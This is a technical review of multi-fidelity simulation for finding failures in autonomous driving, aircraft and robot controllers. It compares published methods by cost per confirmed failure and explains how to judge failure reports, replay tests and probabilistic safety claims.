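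|---|---|---|
| Failures in 50 accurate runs | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |
| Failures in 150 cheap runs | 30 (20%) | 90 (60%) |
| Cheap failures that are real | 18 | 18 |
| Cost of the search | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Cost of the reruns | 30 | 90 |
| Cost per confirmed failure | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Cost per failure, accurate-only search | 10 | 2.5 |

The first search reduces the cost per confirmed failure by 62%, while the second increases it by 55%. Leaving the reruns out of the calculation would make the second search appear to cost only 1.5 per confirmed failure, a saving of 39%.

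The reruns also set a limit that a faster cheap simulator cannot remove. Finding one real failure through cheap runs takes 1/q reruns on average, plus the cheap runs themselves. This costs less than finding it with accurate runs only if

q > h₀ (1 + 1/(r h_c))

When the low-fidelity simulator is very fast, the term in brackets is close to 1. The condition then holds only if failures in the low-fidelity simulator are real more often than accurate runs fail. In the second search, q was 20% and h₀ was 40%, so even a low-fidelity simulator that took no time to run would not have helped in this way.

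The braking car meets the condition easily. If the tester draws settings at random, 38% of accurate runs and 35% of low-fidelity runs fail, and 81% of the low-fidelity failures are real. At a cost ratio of 20 between accurate and low-fidelity runs, finding and confirming a failure takes the equivalent of 1.4 accurate runs with the low-fidelity simulator and 2.6 without it. The low-fidelity simulator stops being worthwhile when the cost ratio falls below about 2.5. These figures don't account for the quarter of real failures that the low-fidelity simulator misses.

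The condition also leaves out an indirect benefit. Low-fidelity runs improve the model, which can lead the search to better settings for its high-fidelity runs and make h_a higher than h₀. A combined search can then save money even when few of the failures it finds at low fidelity are real. The linked model can also reduce the number of reruns. If it predicts that a setting that failed at low fidelity will be safe at high fidelity, the tester can leave that setting until last.

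### Did the papers charge for the reruns?

The 2022 paper does not describe any check of the low-fidelity simulator's failures, so its counts may include spurious ones. This is more likely in the version with noise, because noise can push a safe run over a limit.

The 2024 paper bases its costs on confirmed failures but does not state whether those costs include the reruns used for confirmation. The merge figures suggest that they do not. Even without reruns, a 58% saving requires the two-simulator search to find slightly more confirmed failures per run than the accurate-only search. Including the reruns would raise that requirement, yet the paper reports that the accurate-only search found more than the two-simulator search. This evidence depends on small differences and on swapping the two savings, so it is far from conclusive.

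The answer matters most on the highway, where only 26% of the reported failures were real. Suppose a search with two simulators reported 50 failures. About 13 were real and 37 spurious. Every spurious failure must have come from the less accurate simulator, so confirmation took at least 37 runs of the accurate one, while the search itself used the equivalent of only 34.

Without the 37 reruns, the combined search uses 2.6 accurate runs per confirmed failure. The published 26% saving implies that the accurate-only search uses 3.5. Including the reruns raises the combined search's total to at least 5.5 per confirmed failure, more than the accurate-only search uses.

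The figure of 50 failures is an assumption, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. If the paper did not count reruns, the highway saving disappears when the accurate-only search fails in more than about 9% of its runs (18 of 200).

Wasted reruns would have been much less of a problem for the lander, because 94% of its reported failures were real. Even so, confirming a failure found in the less accurate simulator takes one run in the accurate one. If nearly every accurate run fails anyway, confirming a failure takes about as much computation as finding another one directly.

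### A later test on full driving systems

Neither paper appears to have been independently replicated. The closest later test is by Sorokin and colleagues in 2026, who also chose between two simulators for each run. They used an evolutionary search and a classifier instead of a Gaussian process, so their results cannot confirm the earlier savings. They do show the costs for two complete driving systems and simulators that other people built.

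In these experiments, the low-fidelity simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the high-fidelity ones. In a sample of 592 settings run in both, only 6.5% of the low-fidelity failures also occurred in high fidelity for one driving system, and 9.3% for the other. Searching in the low-fidelity simulator alone was almost useless. In the scenario where a car cuts in from the next lane, 3,675 low-fidelity runs produced no confirmed failure, whereas searching only in high fidelity found 129 on average in two and a half hours.

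The combined search still did better than the accurate-only search in the same amount of time:

| Test | Confirmed failures, accurate-only | Confirmed failures, combined | Share of runs that were real failures, accurate-only | The same, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 | 247 | 21% | 60% |
| Cut-in | 129 | 177 | 40% | 58% |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 44 | 23% | 37% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing better settings, and little came from faster runs. In the braking test, the average time per run fell by only 12%, from 30.1 to 26.5 seconds, while the share of runs that were real failures almost tripled. In the cut-in test, runs took slightly longer than in the accurate-only search. The combined search made 31% fewer accurate runs in total.

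These times also leave out the confirmation reruns, but Sorokin and colleagues give enough detail to set an upper limit on them. In the braking test, each combined search made about 168 low-fidelity runs. If all of them had failed and needed a 30-second rerun, the reruns would have added about 20 seconds per confirmed failure. Adding the time spent collecting training data, divided among six searches, raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With the reruns as well, the worst case is about 83 seconds, well below the 142 seconds for the search that used only the high-fidelity simulator.

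The time saving in the cut-in test is less certain. The combined search took 51 seconds per failure, compared with 70 for the accurate-only search. If collecting the training data took as long as in the braking test, it would add about 25 seconds and remove the saving. A tester would need to reuse the classifier for more than six searches to make up that time.

The faster, low-fidelity simulator also missed some failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the settings that had passed in that simulator and had not been tested in the high-fidelity one. When they reran these settings in the high-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the lane-change test.

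### How much the evidence supports

The savings that Shahrooei and colleagues report are plausible, but a tester should not expect the same percentages elsewhere, because their tasks are small. A cart-pole run takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, and the entropy calculation that chooses the next run probably takes longer. The savings count only simulation, so they are a poor guide to total time unless each run takes minutes.

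The researchers also built the less accurate simulators themselves, by changing settings such as the strength of the push or the politeness of other drivers. The gap between simulators was therefore partly their choice, and it greatly affected how much the search saved. The search saved 65% on the lander, where the less accurate simulator used more than a fifth as much compute as the accurate one but its failures were reliable. It saved at most 26% on the highway, where the less accurate simulator used a fourteenth as much compute but its failures were unreliable.

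Tests in other fields support the same caution. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues warn that searches with several sources can cost more than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In the chemistry tests of Sabanza-Gil and colleagues, the successful searches made less than 40% of their runs in the accurate source. All of the two-simulator searches in the 2024 paper were below that share, but the merge search with three simulators was at 50% and probably saved only 2.7%.

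Sabanza-Gil and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on when the search stopped. On their test functions, the combined search did worse than the ordinary one both when the target was easy to reach and when it was the exact optimum. The 2024 savings all come from searches of 200 runs, so a tester limited to 30 accurate runs may see a different result.

Another limitation is that both papers compare methods by the number of failures found, and neither reports how much computation it took to find the first. For a tester who needs a single failure, that is the only figure that matters. The code for both papers is public, so another group could measure it and record the computation used for reruns separately.

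A tester can roughly estimate these quantities without waiting for such a study. The starting runs give the cost ratio and how often each simulator shows a failure, and rerunning the first ten low-fidelity failures in the accurate simulator gives q. Ten reruns are too few to tell a q of 30% from 50%, but usually enough to tell 10% from 80%. If q is clearly lower than the share of accurate runs that fail, the tester should stop collecting low-fidelity failures and keep the low-fidelity simulator only if its results improve the model's predictions.

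## Other ways to save accurate simulator runs

A linked GP uses simulators chosen in advance and learns only the robustness of each run. Other methods tune the simulator's settings, adapt a whole failing run from one simulator to another, or build the faster simulator from accurate runs. Some papers report much larger savings than Shahrooei and colleagues, partly because they leave out the confirmation reruns or compare their methods with random sampling.

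### Learning which settings to lower

A three-dimensional driving simulator has many settings that affect its speed, such as how far the camera sees and whether objects cast shadows. Sixteen on/off settings would give 65,536 combinations, too many to compare one by one. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learns 16 such settings while also learning which situations make the car fail. The experiments used a commercial simulator from Applied Intuition and a car with a camera, a laser sensor and a neural network that recognises vehicles and people. The situations came from ten types of crash involving autonomous vehicles, eight of which were used for training.

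Each training round runs one situation in both the accurate simulator and a faster version of it. A setting's value scores a success if the two agree on pass or fail and the faster run stays within a limit, for example 30% of the accurate run's time. Suppose two simulation steps per second has succeeded in eight of ten rounds. The program describes that value's success rate with a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3, which has a mean of 0.75. Before the next round, it draws a random success rate from each value's distribution and uses the value with the highest draw. Values with few trials have wide distributions, so they can still be chosen. The program learns which situations are dangerous in the same way, except that a success there means a failure in the accurate simulator.

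Schlichting and colleagues trained their method for 500 rounds under each of three time limits. All three versions converged to two simulation steps per second instead of ten, with no shadows. The baseline was random sampling in the accurate simulator, where 17% of runs failed. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and adds the computation needed to rerun every failure found with the less accurate settings.

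| Time limit | Cheap runs that found a real failure | Running time relative to an accurate run | Published speed-up | Speed-up with reruns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 0.26 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 74% | 0.25 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 29% | 0.22 | 7.9 | 3.3 |

The published speed-up is the share of real failures divided by the running time, relative to random sampling. In the best case, runs were four times as fast and found a real failure more than four times as often. Reruns cancel the gain in speed. When 74% of fast runs find a real failure, at least 74% of them need an accurate rerun, so a fast run and its share of the reruns take about as long as one accurate run. The tester could have run the same situations in the accurate simulator and found at least as many failures per run. The remaining gain comes from choosing better situations than random sampling does, which any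 good search should do.

The learned settings are more useful when testing continues. On the two types of crash left out of training, a program that started with these settings found 50 to 100% more failures in the same time than one that had to relearn them. Although every training round used both simulators, training overtook random sampling after 50 to 80 minutes.

The main weakness is that the program learns each parameter separately. If a faulty controller crashes when the car is fast on a slippery road or slow on a dry one, every speed and friction value looks equally dangerous on its own, and half of the draws are safe combinations. A GP can represent such a pattern. The bandit method suits a tester who has a simulator with many settings, no idea which matter, and many situations still to test.

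### Simulator settings as variables in the search

Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, write the same problem as two nested minimisations. With f for the cheap simulator's settings, the inner one is ordinary falsification:

e*(f) = argmin ρ(e; f), with e in E

The outer one chooses the settings that make cheap trajectories most like accurate ones:

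f* = argmin Σ ℓ(ξ_accurate, ξ_cheap(f))

The sum runs over a sample of tasks and situations, and ℓ measures the difference between two trajectories, for instance their mean squared distance.

Suppose the low-fidelity braking simulator had an adjustable delay and an adjustable limit on deceleration. The outer minimisation would set the delay to 0.5 seconds and raise the limit until it had no effect, which would reproduce the accurate simulator exactly. The objective has no term for running time, so it favours the most accurate settings available, however slow they are. Schlichting and colleagues avoid this with their time limit.

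The analysis consists of six theorems on continuity, convergence, sensitivity and the number of runs. The most useful for a tester limits how much the settings can change the robustness:

|ρ(e; f₁) − ρ(e; f₂)| ≤ C‖f₁ − f₂‖

For the braking car, changing the delay by one second changes the margin by at most 25 m, because the car drives at no more than 25 m/s. If the faster simulator differed from the accurate one only in leaving out the half-second delay, a margin above 12.5 m in the faster simulator would prove that the car also stops in the accurate one, and the tester could skip the accurate run.

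However, the theorem assumes continuity in f, which is what a tester would most need to establish. Its proof takes this continuity from the first theorem, which covers only changes in e. A learned controller that switches action can break either kind of continuity, and C is rarely known for a black box. The convergence theorem also relies on "suitable conditions" for the optimisation algorithm. Another result gives the total number of runs as the product of the inner steps, the outer steps and the runs per step, so 100 inner and 20 outer steps need at least 2,000 runs. Baheri and Kochenderfer report no experiments, so their paper offers a way to state the problem but no tested procedure.

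### Carrying a failing run into the accurate simulator

A scenario that causes a failure in a less accurate simulator often nearly causes one in the accurate simulator. For example, the car might miss a pedestrian but hit them if they stepped out half a second later. Rerunning only the original scenario would reject the failure as spurious, whereas searching near it might find a real one.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this for failures that develop over many time steps. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances, such as the pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise. Its reward adds up the logarithms of their probabilities, with a large penalty if no failure occurs, so the highest reward belongs to the most likely failure. The transfer uses a method called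 the backward algorithm:

1. Train the program in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Replay the same disturbances in the accurate simulator and record the states the run passes through.
3. Start new accurate runs ten steps before the end of that recording, and train until one of them fails.
4. Move the starting point four steps back and train again, until the runs start at the beginning.
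5. Reject the cheap failure as spurious if five starting points in a row produce no failure.

Runs that start near the end of the recording are short, and a failure is easy to find because the car is already close to the pedestrian. When later runs start from earlier points in the recording, the program has already learned how to finish them. The first short runs also eliminate many spurious failures, which saves computation.

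In four tests, a hand-written driver model drove a car towards a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 m/s. The table compares the backward algorithm with adaptive stress testing run directly in the accurate simulator. "Reused" means that training in the accurate simulator began with the neural network from the less accurate one. The last column, calculated from the others, gives how many times as fast the less accurate simulator must run each step for the backward algorithm without reuse to match the total time of direct testing.

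| What the cheap simulator changes | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, fresh network | Accurate steps, reused network | Speed ratio to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 1.0 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 1.7 |
| No filter on position readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 4.3 |
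| No simulated laser sensor | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 0.8 |

The cut in accurate steps is large in every row, but the total computing time also depends on the less accurate steps. Rounding doesn't make a simulator faster, so every step in the second test would take equally long, and the fresh version needed 70,520 of them against 46,800 for the direct search. The laser-sensor test is the most convincing, because leaving out a simulated sensor does save time and the method needed fewer than 5% of the accurate steps. Koren and colleagues report no repeats of these tests, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between training runs. They also mention other cases in which the reused network found no failure and a fresh one did.

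In a further trial with NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, the method found a failure in 4,060 accurate steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a typical direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days, although nobody ran one for comparison.

The method requires a simulator that can start from the middle of a run. It is also a poor choice for finding failures that have no counterpart in the less accurate simulator, since every search begins from a failure found there. It suits a tester who wants to find one likely failure when disturbances change throughout the run. For the braking car, where speed and friction stay fixed, a GP is simpler.

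### Passing information in both directions

The backward algorithm never returns to the less accurate simulator. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, let a reinforcement-learning program switch back and forth between the less accurate simulator and the accurate one. The program counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a state-action pair as known once its count is high enough. In their test, it switched to the accurate simulator after ten known pairs in a row. After five unknown pairs, it switched back if it had not yet covered that situation in the less accurate simulator either.

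When the program moves to a more accurate simulator, it starts from the action values it learned in the less accurate one. When it moves back, it replaces its model of the less accurate simulator's behaviour with measurements from the more accurate one wherever it has enough of them, which makes later runs at the lower level more realistic. To avoid repeating a failure it has already learned to cause, the program lowers the reward for the step on which that failure depends most.

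The test used only a four-by-four grid, on which an opponent tried to collide with an agent or block its way to a goal. In the accurate simulator, puddles made 80% of moves fail, while the less accurate one ignored them. Over 25 trials, the combined search at first found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the accurate simulator alone. The advantage disappeared once both searches had converged.

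This grid has five actions and 256 combinations of positions, so the program needs counts for 1,280 pairs. Eight continuous quantities, each divided into ten levels, would give 100 million states. Beard and Baheri acknowledge that the method handles only discrete problems and needs to scale better. Until it does, the backward algorithm is more practical for a driving simulator.

### Building the cheap simulator from accurate runs

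Sometimes there is no cheap simulator to start from. ARIsTEO, presented by Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, makes its own:

1. Run the accurate simulator once and record its inputs and outputs over time.
2. Fit a fast model that predicts each output from recent inputs and outputs.
3. Search the fast model for a violation, using 100 or more of its runs.
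4. Run the resulting input in the accurate simulator.
5. If the requirement fails there, stop. Otherwise add the new recording to the data, refit the model and return to step 3.

One accurate run can be enough to start learning from because it contains many time steps. The industrial example was a satellite whose pointing error had to stay below 2 degrees for 24 hours. One simulation took about 84 minutes and gave almost 2.8 million time steps. The inputs were four temperature signals with 16 control points each, or 64 parameters, which is a lot for an ordinary GP.

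Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which searches the accurate simulator directly. Repeating the comparison enough times on the satellite would have taken decades, so they used five small models and repeated each search 100 times. On three models, ARIsTEO found a violation in 75% of searches and S-TaLiRo in 35%. On the other two, both tools found one in only 6 to 7% of searches. Across all five, ARIsTEO's success rate was about double S-TaLiRo's, a difference of 23.9 percentage points.

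Menghi and colleagues calculated the reported 31.3% time saving rather than measuring it directly, because the small models run too fast to show a saving. They measured how long each tool's iterations took on the satellite, then multiplied those times by the number of iterations each tool used on the small models. The resulting averages were about 19 hours for ARIsTEO and 25 for S-TaLiRo, a saving of 24% relative to S-TaLiRo's time. The whole saving came from needing fewer iterations, since each ARIsTEO iteration took 18% longer than an S-TaLiRo one.

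For the satellite, ARIsTEO found a violation of each of three requirements under two sets of input ranges, taking about four hours each time. S-TaLiRo found none for the two stricter requirements in four hours, but it could complete only about two runs in that time, so its failure is weak evidence about how the two search methods compare. ARIsTEO found a violation the first time it checked a candidate in the accurate simulator, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

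The fast model has to fit the system well. Menghi and colleagues tried 35 kinds and chose a linear one, but ARIsTEO's uneven contest results suggest that no single kind suits every system. This approach is a reasonable option when a run takes an hour or more, the input is a long signal and the simulator records its outputs. A camera image would be much harder to predict this way.

### Driving tests that predict agreement or outcomes

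Sorokin and colleagues compared two ways of replacing accurate runs in driving tests. Their classifier estimates the probability that both simulators agree on a setting, and the program uses the less accurate simulator only if that probability is above 0.8. The alternative uses a surrogate model, which predicts the margins directly from accurate data. If the whole range of likely margins is on one side of the pass/fail limit, the program accepts the prediction without running either simulator.

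All searches for a given test had the same time budget, which was 2.5 to 6 hours depending on the test. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by how the runs unfolded and counted how many groups each method reached.

| Test | Confirmed failures: accurate-only, surrogate, classifier | Groups of failures reached: accurate-only, surrogate, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76, 164, 247 | 60%, 11%, 94% |
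| Cut-in | 129, 88, 177 | 83%, 17%, 100% |
| Highway lane change | 16, 37, 44 | 77%, 55%, 88% |

In the braking test, the search with the surrogate found more than twice as many failures as the search that used only the accurate simulator, but most were variations of the same few failures.

The classifier did best on both measures, though its predictions explain less of the gain than Sorokin and colleagues suggest. In the lane-change test, it found only 22% more failures than a version they ran that chose the simulator at random. This implies about 36 failures for random choice, compared with 16 for the accurate-only search. About 20 of the classifier's 28 extra failures over that search therefore came from mixing the simulators, without any prediction. It is unclear why mixing helped so much. The result suggests that testers could try choosing the simulator at random, which is easy to do,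 before training a classifier.

Sorokin and colleagues also cite MFBO-Drive, a 2026 method by Osikowicz and colleagues that applies multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation to driving tests and adjusts the accuracy of each run. The linked approach has therefore been applied beyond the small tasks on which Shahrooei and colleagues tested it.

### Robot policies and learned world models

Even a conventional simulator can take a lot of work to build for a robot that folds cloth or stacks cups. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy can act on these predictions instead of on a real scene. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calls stress-testing policies in controllable world models a promising direction.

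To save accurate simulator runs, a world model would have to fail under the same conditions as the real system. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this for seven world models by comparing them with 6,500 runs in two conventional simulators and 400 on a humanoid robot. The models' rates of planning errors (such as reaching for the wrong object) and execution errors (such as dropping it) differed from those in RoboTwin, one of the simulators, by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average.

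Another part of the benchmark, closer to falsification, uses pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate drops sharply, for instance because an object has moved. On RoboTwin, the world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases. For example, if the true success rate fell from 90% to 30%, a model might show it falling only to 70%. A search in such a model would get a weak signal where failures begin and could miss them. Because the pairs were chosen for their sharp drops, the figure doesn't show how often world models predict failures that don't occur. The benchmark also didn't include a search, so it doesn't measure how many accurate simulator runs each confirmed failure would take.

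The evidence for conventional simulation is stronger. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it. Failures found in simulation also occurred on real robots, in tests of one grasping policy and one insertion policy. For now, a tester with a working physics simulator has little reason to replace it with a world model. A tester without a simulator should take a sample of the tests that the controller passes in the world model and repeat them on the real robot.

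### What each method needs and saves

| Method | What it needs | What it saved in tests | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator settings (SAVME) | Many adjustable settings, and both simulators during training | Up to 18 times faster than random sampling, or 4.4 with reruns | Treats parameters as independent |
| Joint optimisation of settings and failures | Robustness that changes smoothly with the settings | Untested | Ignores running time |
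| Two-way reinforcement learning | A small number of discrete states | Up to six times the failures per sample, early on | Too many states in realistic systems |
| Backward algorithm | A simulator that can start mid-run | 56 to 95% of accurate steps with a fresh network | Misses failures unlike any cheap one |
| ARIsTEO | Recorded inputs and outputs | About 24% of the time, by calculation | The fitted model is too crude |
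| Agreement classifier | Several hundred settings run in both simulators | 31% fewer accurate runs and twice the failures | Trusts cheap passes that are missed failures |
| Learned world model | Recordings of the robot | No measured saving in a search | Understates how sharply success drops |

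## Judging the result: real failures, spurious ones and searches that find none

Whoever receives the test report has to decide whether to approve the controller. A reported failure is a good reason to refuse only if it could also happen in the real system. If the search found no failures, that is a good reason to approve only if it would probably have found one that existed.

### Rerunning each failure

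A test report should state which simulator produced each failure and whether the tester reran the fast simulator's failures in the accurate one. In tests by Shahrooei and colleagues, the share of reported failures that were real ranged from 23% to 94%.

If the accurate simulator contains random elements, one passing rerun doesn't show that a failure was spurious. A setting that fails in a quarter of its runs passes a single rerun 75% of the time, so it takes 11 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

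It also helps to rerun a failure with slightly different settings. At 23 m/s, the braking car fails at friction 0.6 and keeps failing until friction reaches about 0.70. At 22.5 m/s and friction 0.65, it overshoots by only 0.9 m, and raising friction to 0.67 makes the run safe. Both failures are real in the simulator, but the second is less likely to reappear on a test track, where nobody can set friction that precisely.

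### Replaying failures on a real car

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) directly compares simulated and real tests. A Lincoln car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. Three parameters controlled when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

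In simulation, 2% of the 1,294 runs violated the requirement. The researchers chose two of these failures, three marginal cases and two clearly safe ones. They staged all seven on a test track in California, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
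| Failure 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

When the simulated failures were tried on the track, five of eight runs (63%) were unsafe, including one collision. Of the 15 track runs of other cases, 14 (93%) were safe. If all 23 runs had been equally risky, there would have been a less than 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among the eight runs of simulated failures. Failure in simulation did indicate real danger, but eight runs are far too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely.

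Repeats of the same case varied widely, partly because a track is harder to control than a simulator. For example, an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Two of the four runs of Failure 1 were safe, so one safe run on the track would not have been a good reason to dismiss it. The researchers also avoided a second group of simulated failures because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. The 63% figure therefore applies to failures that were fairly easy to stage.

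Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that rate, a tester can replay only one or two failures of each kind. Some cases that were safe in simulation should also be replayed, because this is the only way to find failures that the simulation doesn't show. For aircraft, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* suggests choosing test points that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulation.

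If hardware tests are impossible, a second accurate simulator is the next best check. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports a recommendation to use several simulators. It also raises the concern that scenarios that cause failures in simulation may never occur on a real road.

### How likely the setting is

The braking car's worst failure is at 25 m/s and friction 0.3, but few drivers would go that fast on ice. Suppose road data show that speed averages 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and friction averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the two are independent and follow normal distributions, cut off at the ends of the stated ranges. The likelihoods below are relative to that of the most common combination, 20 m/s and friction 0.75.

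| Speed and friction | Robustness | Impact speed | Relative likelihood | Margin with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, 0.3 | −68.7 m | 20.1 m/s | 0.000002 | −56.2 m |
| 25 m/s, 0.6 | −15.6 m | 13.5 m/s | 0.014 | −3.1 m |
| 23 m/s, 0.6 | −6.4 m | 8.7 m/s | 0.11 | +5.1 m |
| 20 m/s, 0.45 | −5.3 m | 6.8 m/s | 0.011 | +4.7 m |
| 22.5 m/s, 0.65 | −0.9 m | 3.5 m/s | 0.28 | +10.3 m |

The icy case ranks first by robustness, and the mild overshoot at 22.5 m/s ranks last. Ranking by likelihood reverses this order, because the mild overshoot is about 160,000 times as likely as the icy case. But likelihood alone is not a good ranking either, because a bump at 3.5 m/s does much less harm than a crash at 13.5 m/s.

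One compromise is to multiply the likelihood by the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the energy of the crash. The failure at 23 m/s then ranks first, with a score of 8.0. The overshoot at 22.5 m/s scores 3.4, the crash at 25 m/s and friction 0.6 scores 2.6, and the icy case scores less than 0.001.

The same probabilities give the overall failure rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define it as the probability that a randomly selected scenario causes a failure:

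P_fail = ∫ 1[ρ(e) < 0] p(e) de

Here p(e) is the probability density of setting e in use, and 1[ρ(e) < 0] equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For the braking car, the failure rate is about 7%, compared with 38% when all combinations are equally likely. If the average friction falls to 0.6, as it might in a rainy region, the rate rises to 28% with the same controller. The assumption of independence also affects the result, since drivers tend to slow down on slippery roads.

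### Whether the controller is to blame

The last column of the table shows that a faster reaction could prevent only the last three failures. Preventing the first two would require a lower speed.

The requirement can also be flawed. On the test track, a run with a minimum distance of 2.06 m was a collision, but the run with the smallest distance, 1.58 m, was not. The researchers measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper and only 0.95 m from the side, so a pedestrian beside the car can be closer to its centre than one whom the bumper has already hit. Ranking those two runs by robustness would put the run without a collision first. Measuring from the surface of the car would correct this, and the researchers planned to do so.

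Engineers can quickly test the requirement by watching recordings of a few failures and near misses and ranking them without seeing their scores. If their ranking differs from the order of the scores, they should rewrite the requirement before anyone repairs the controller.

### Whether the failures differ

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* tested a neural network that detects runways. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, but these failures formed only a few separate regions. The number of regions is more useful to an engineer than the number of failed runs.

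The report should give one example from each group of similar failures, preferably the most likely one.

If the tester drew the settings at random, the groups also indicate how much is still undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new group is the number of groups with exactly one member divided by the number of failures. With 40 failures in six groups, two of which have a single member, the estimate is 2/40, or 5%. The formula doesn't apply to failures from a guided search, because such a search returns to some regions much more often than others.

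### Why an empty search is weak evidence

If 200 independent random runs all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that failures fill less than 1.5% of the search space. Guided runs don't count towards this bound, because the optimiser selects them using its model and may leave whole regions untested. If only 40 of the 200 runs were random, the bound rises to 7.2%.

Chance also affects whether a guided search succeeds. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) tested an F-16 autopilot that must keep the aircraft above the ground for 15 seconds. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. With a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, only four of 50 searches found a crash, with up to 5,000 runs per search. At that rate, a single search has a 92% chance of finding no crash, and there is a 43% chance that ten searches would all find none.

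Some reports instead give a coverage figure, such as the share of predefined road situations that the tests included. Zhao and colleagues object that such figures show which parts of the space the tests reached but don't translate into a level of risk. The figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of where to divide continuous quantities such as speed, so the same tests can give different figures.

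### When a model can support a claim of safety

Ghosh and colleagues prove a probabilistic guarantee for some searches that find no failures. If the combined lower bound from their tree of predicates is above zero for every setting, the controller meets the requirement throughout the allowed ranges with probability at least 1 − δ, where the tester chooses δ (for example, 0.05).

The theorem holds for one particular width of the bounds. In lᵢ(e) = mᵢ(e) − β sᵢ(e), the multiplier has to be

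β = ΣBᵢ + 4σ √(1 + ln(1/δ) + ΣIᵢ)

The sums are over the predicates. σ is the noise level, and Iᵢ measures how much information the runs so far have given about predicate i. Bᵢ is an upper limit on how complicated that predicate is as a function of the environment parameters.

The function's norm measures its complexity. One can picture the function as a sum of bumps shaped like the kernel. A function with sharp changes needs more and higher bumps than a gently sloping one, and has a larger norm. Because the formula adds up the Bᵢ, requirements with more predicates need wider bounds.

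Simulation can show that a proposed limit B on the function's norm is too low, but never that it is high enough. For the braking car at friction 0.6, the three runs at 15, 20 and 25 m/s imply a norm of at least 1.5 under the model used earlier. Further runs may raise this minimum but can't establish a maximum, because the function could always change sharply between the tested speeds. An engineer might derive a limit from the equations of a simple system, but has no such equations for a neural network in a black-box simulator. If the network switches between actions, the robustness can jump, and a function with a jump has no finite norm under the usual kernels, so no value of B is correct.

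If the assumed limit is wrong, the theorem's test can certify an unsafe controller. For example, at friction 0.6, the learned controller that waits 1.5 seconds before braking when the car approaches at less than 18 m/s passes at 15 and 20 m/s, with margins of 8.4 and 6.0 m. If the tester assumes that B = 2 and that there is no noise, β is also 2, and the lower bound is at least 0.8 m everywhere between these speeds. The two results are consistent with the assumption, and after only these two runs the test declares the controller safe over the whole range, but the controller fails between 17 and 18 m/s.

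Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, after a certain number of runs, the lowest robustness found is probably within a chosen distance of the true minimum. The number of runs needed depends on the same norms. An approver who reads "verified with 95% probability" should ask for the value of B and the reason for it, because the 95% has no basis if the tester chose β by habit.

### Part-X: dividing the space into safe and unsafe regions

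Part-X aims to show where failures could still be and how much of the space they could fill. Its GPs each cover only one region, so a jump in one place doesn't spoil the predictions everywhere else. The method works like this:

1. Start with the whole space as one undecided region.
2. In each undecided region, run a spread of settings, fit a GP, and add a few runs chosen by expected improvement.
3. Use the GP to estimate how low and how high robustness could plausibly be in the region.
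4. Label the region safe if even the low estimate is above zero, and unsafe if even the high estimate is below zero.
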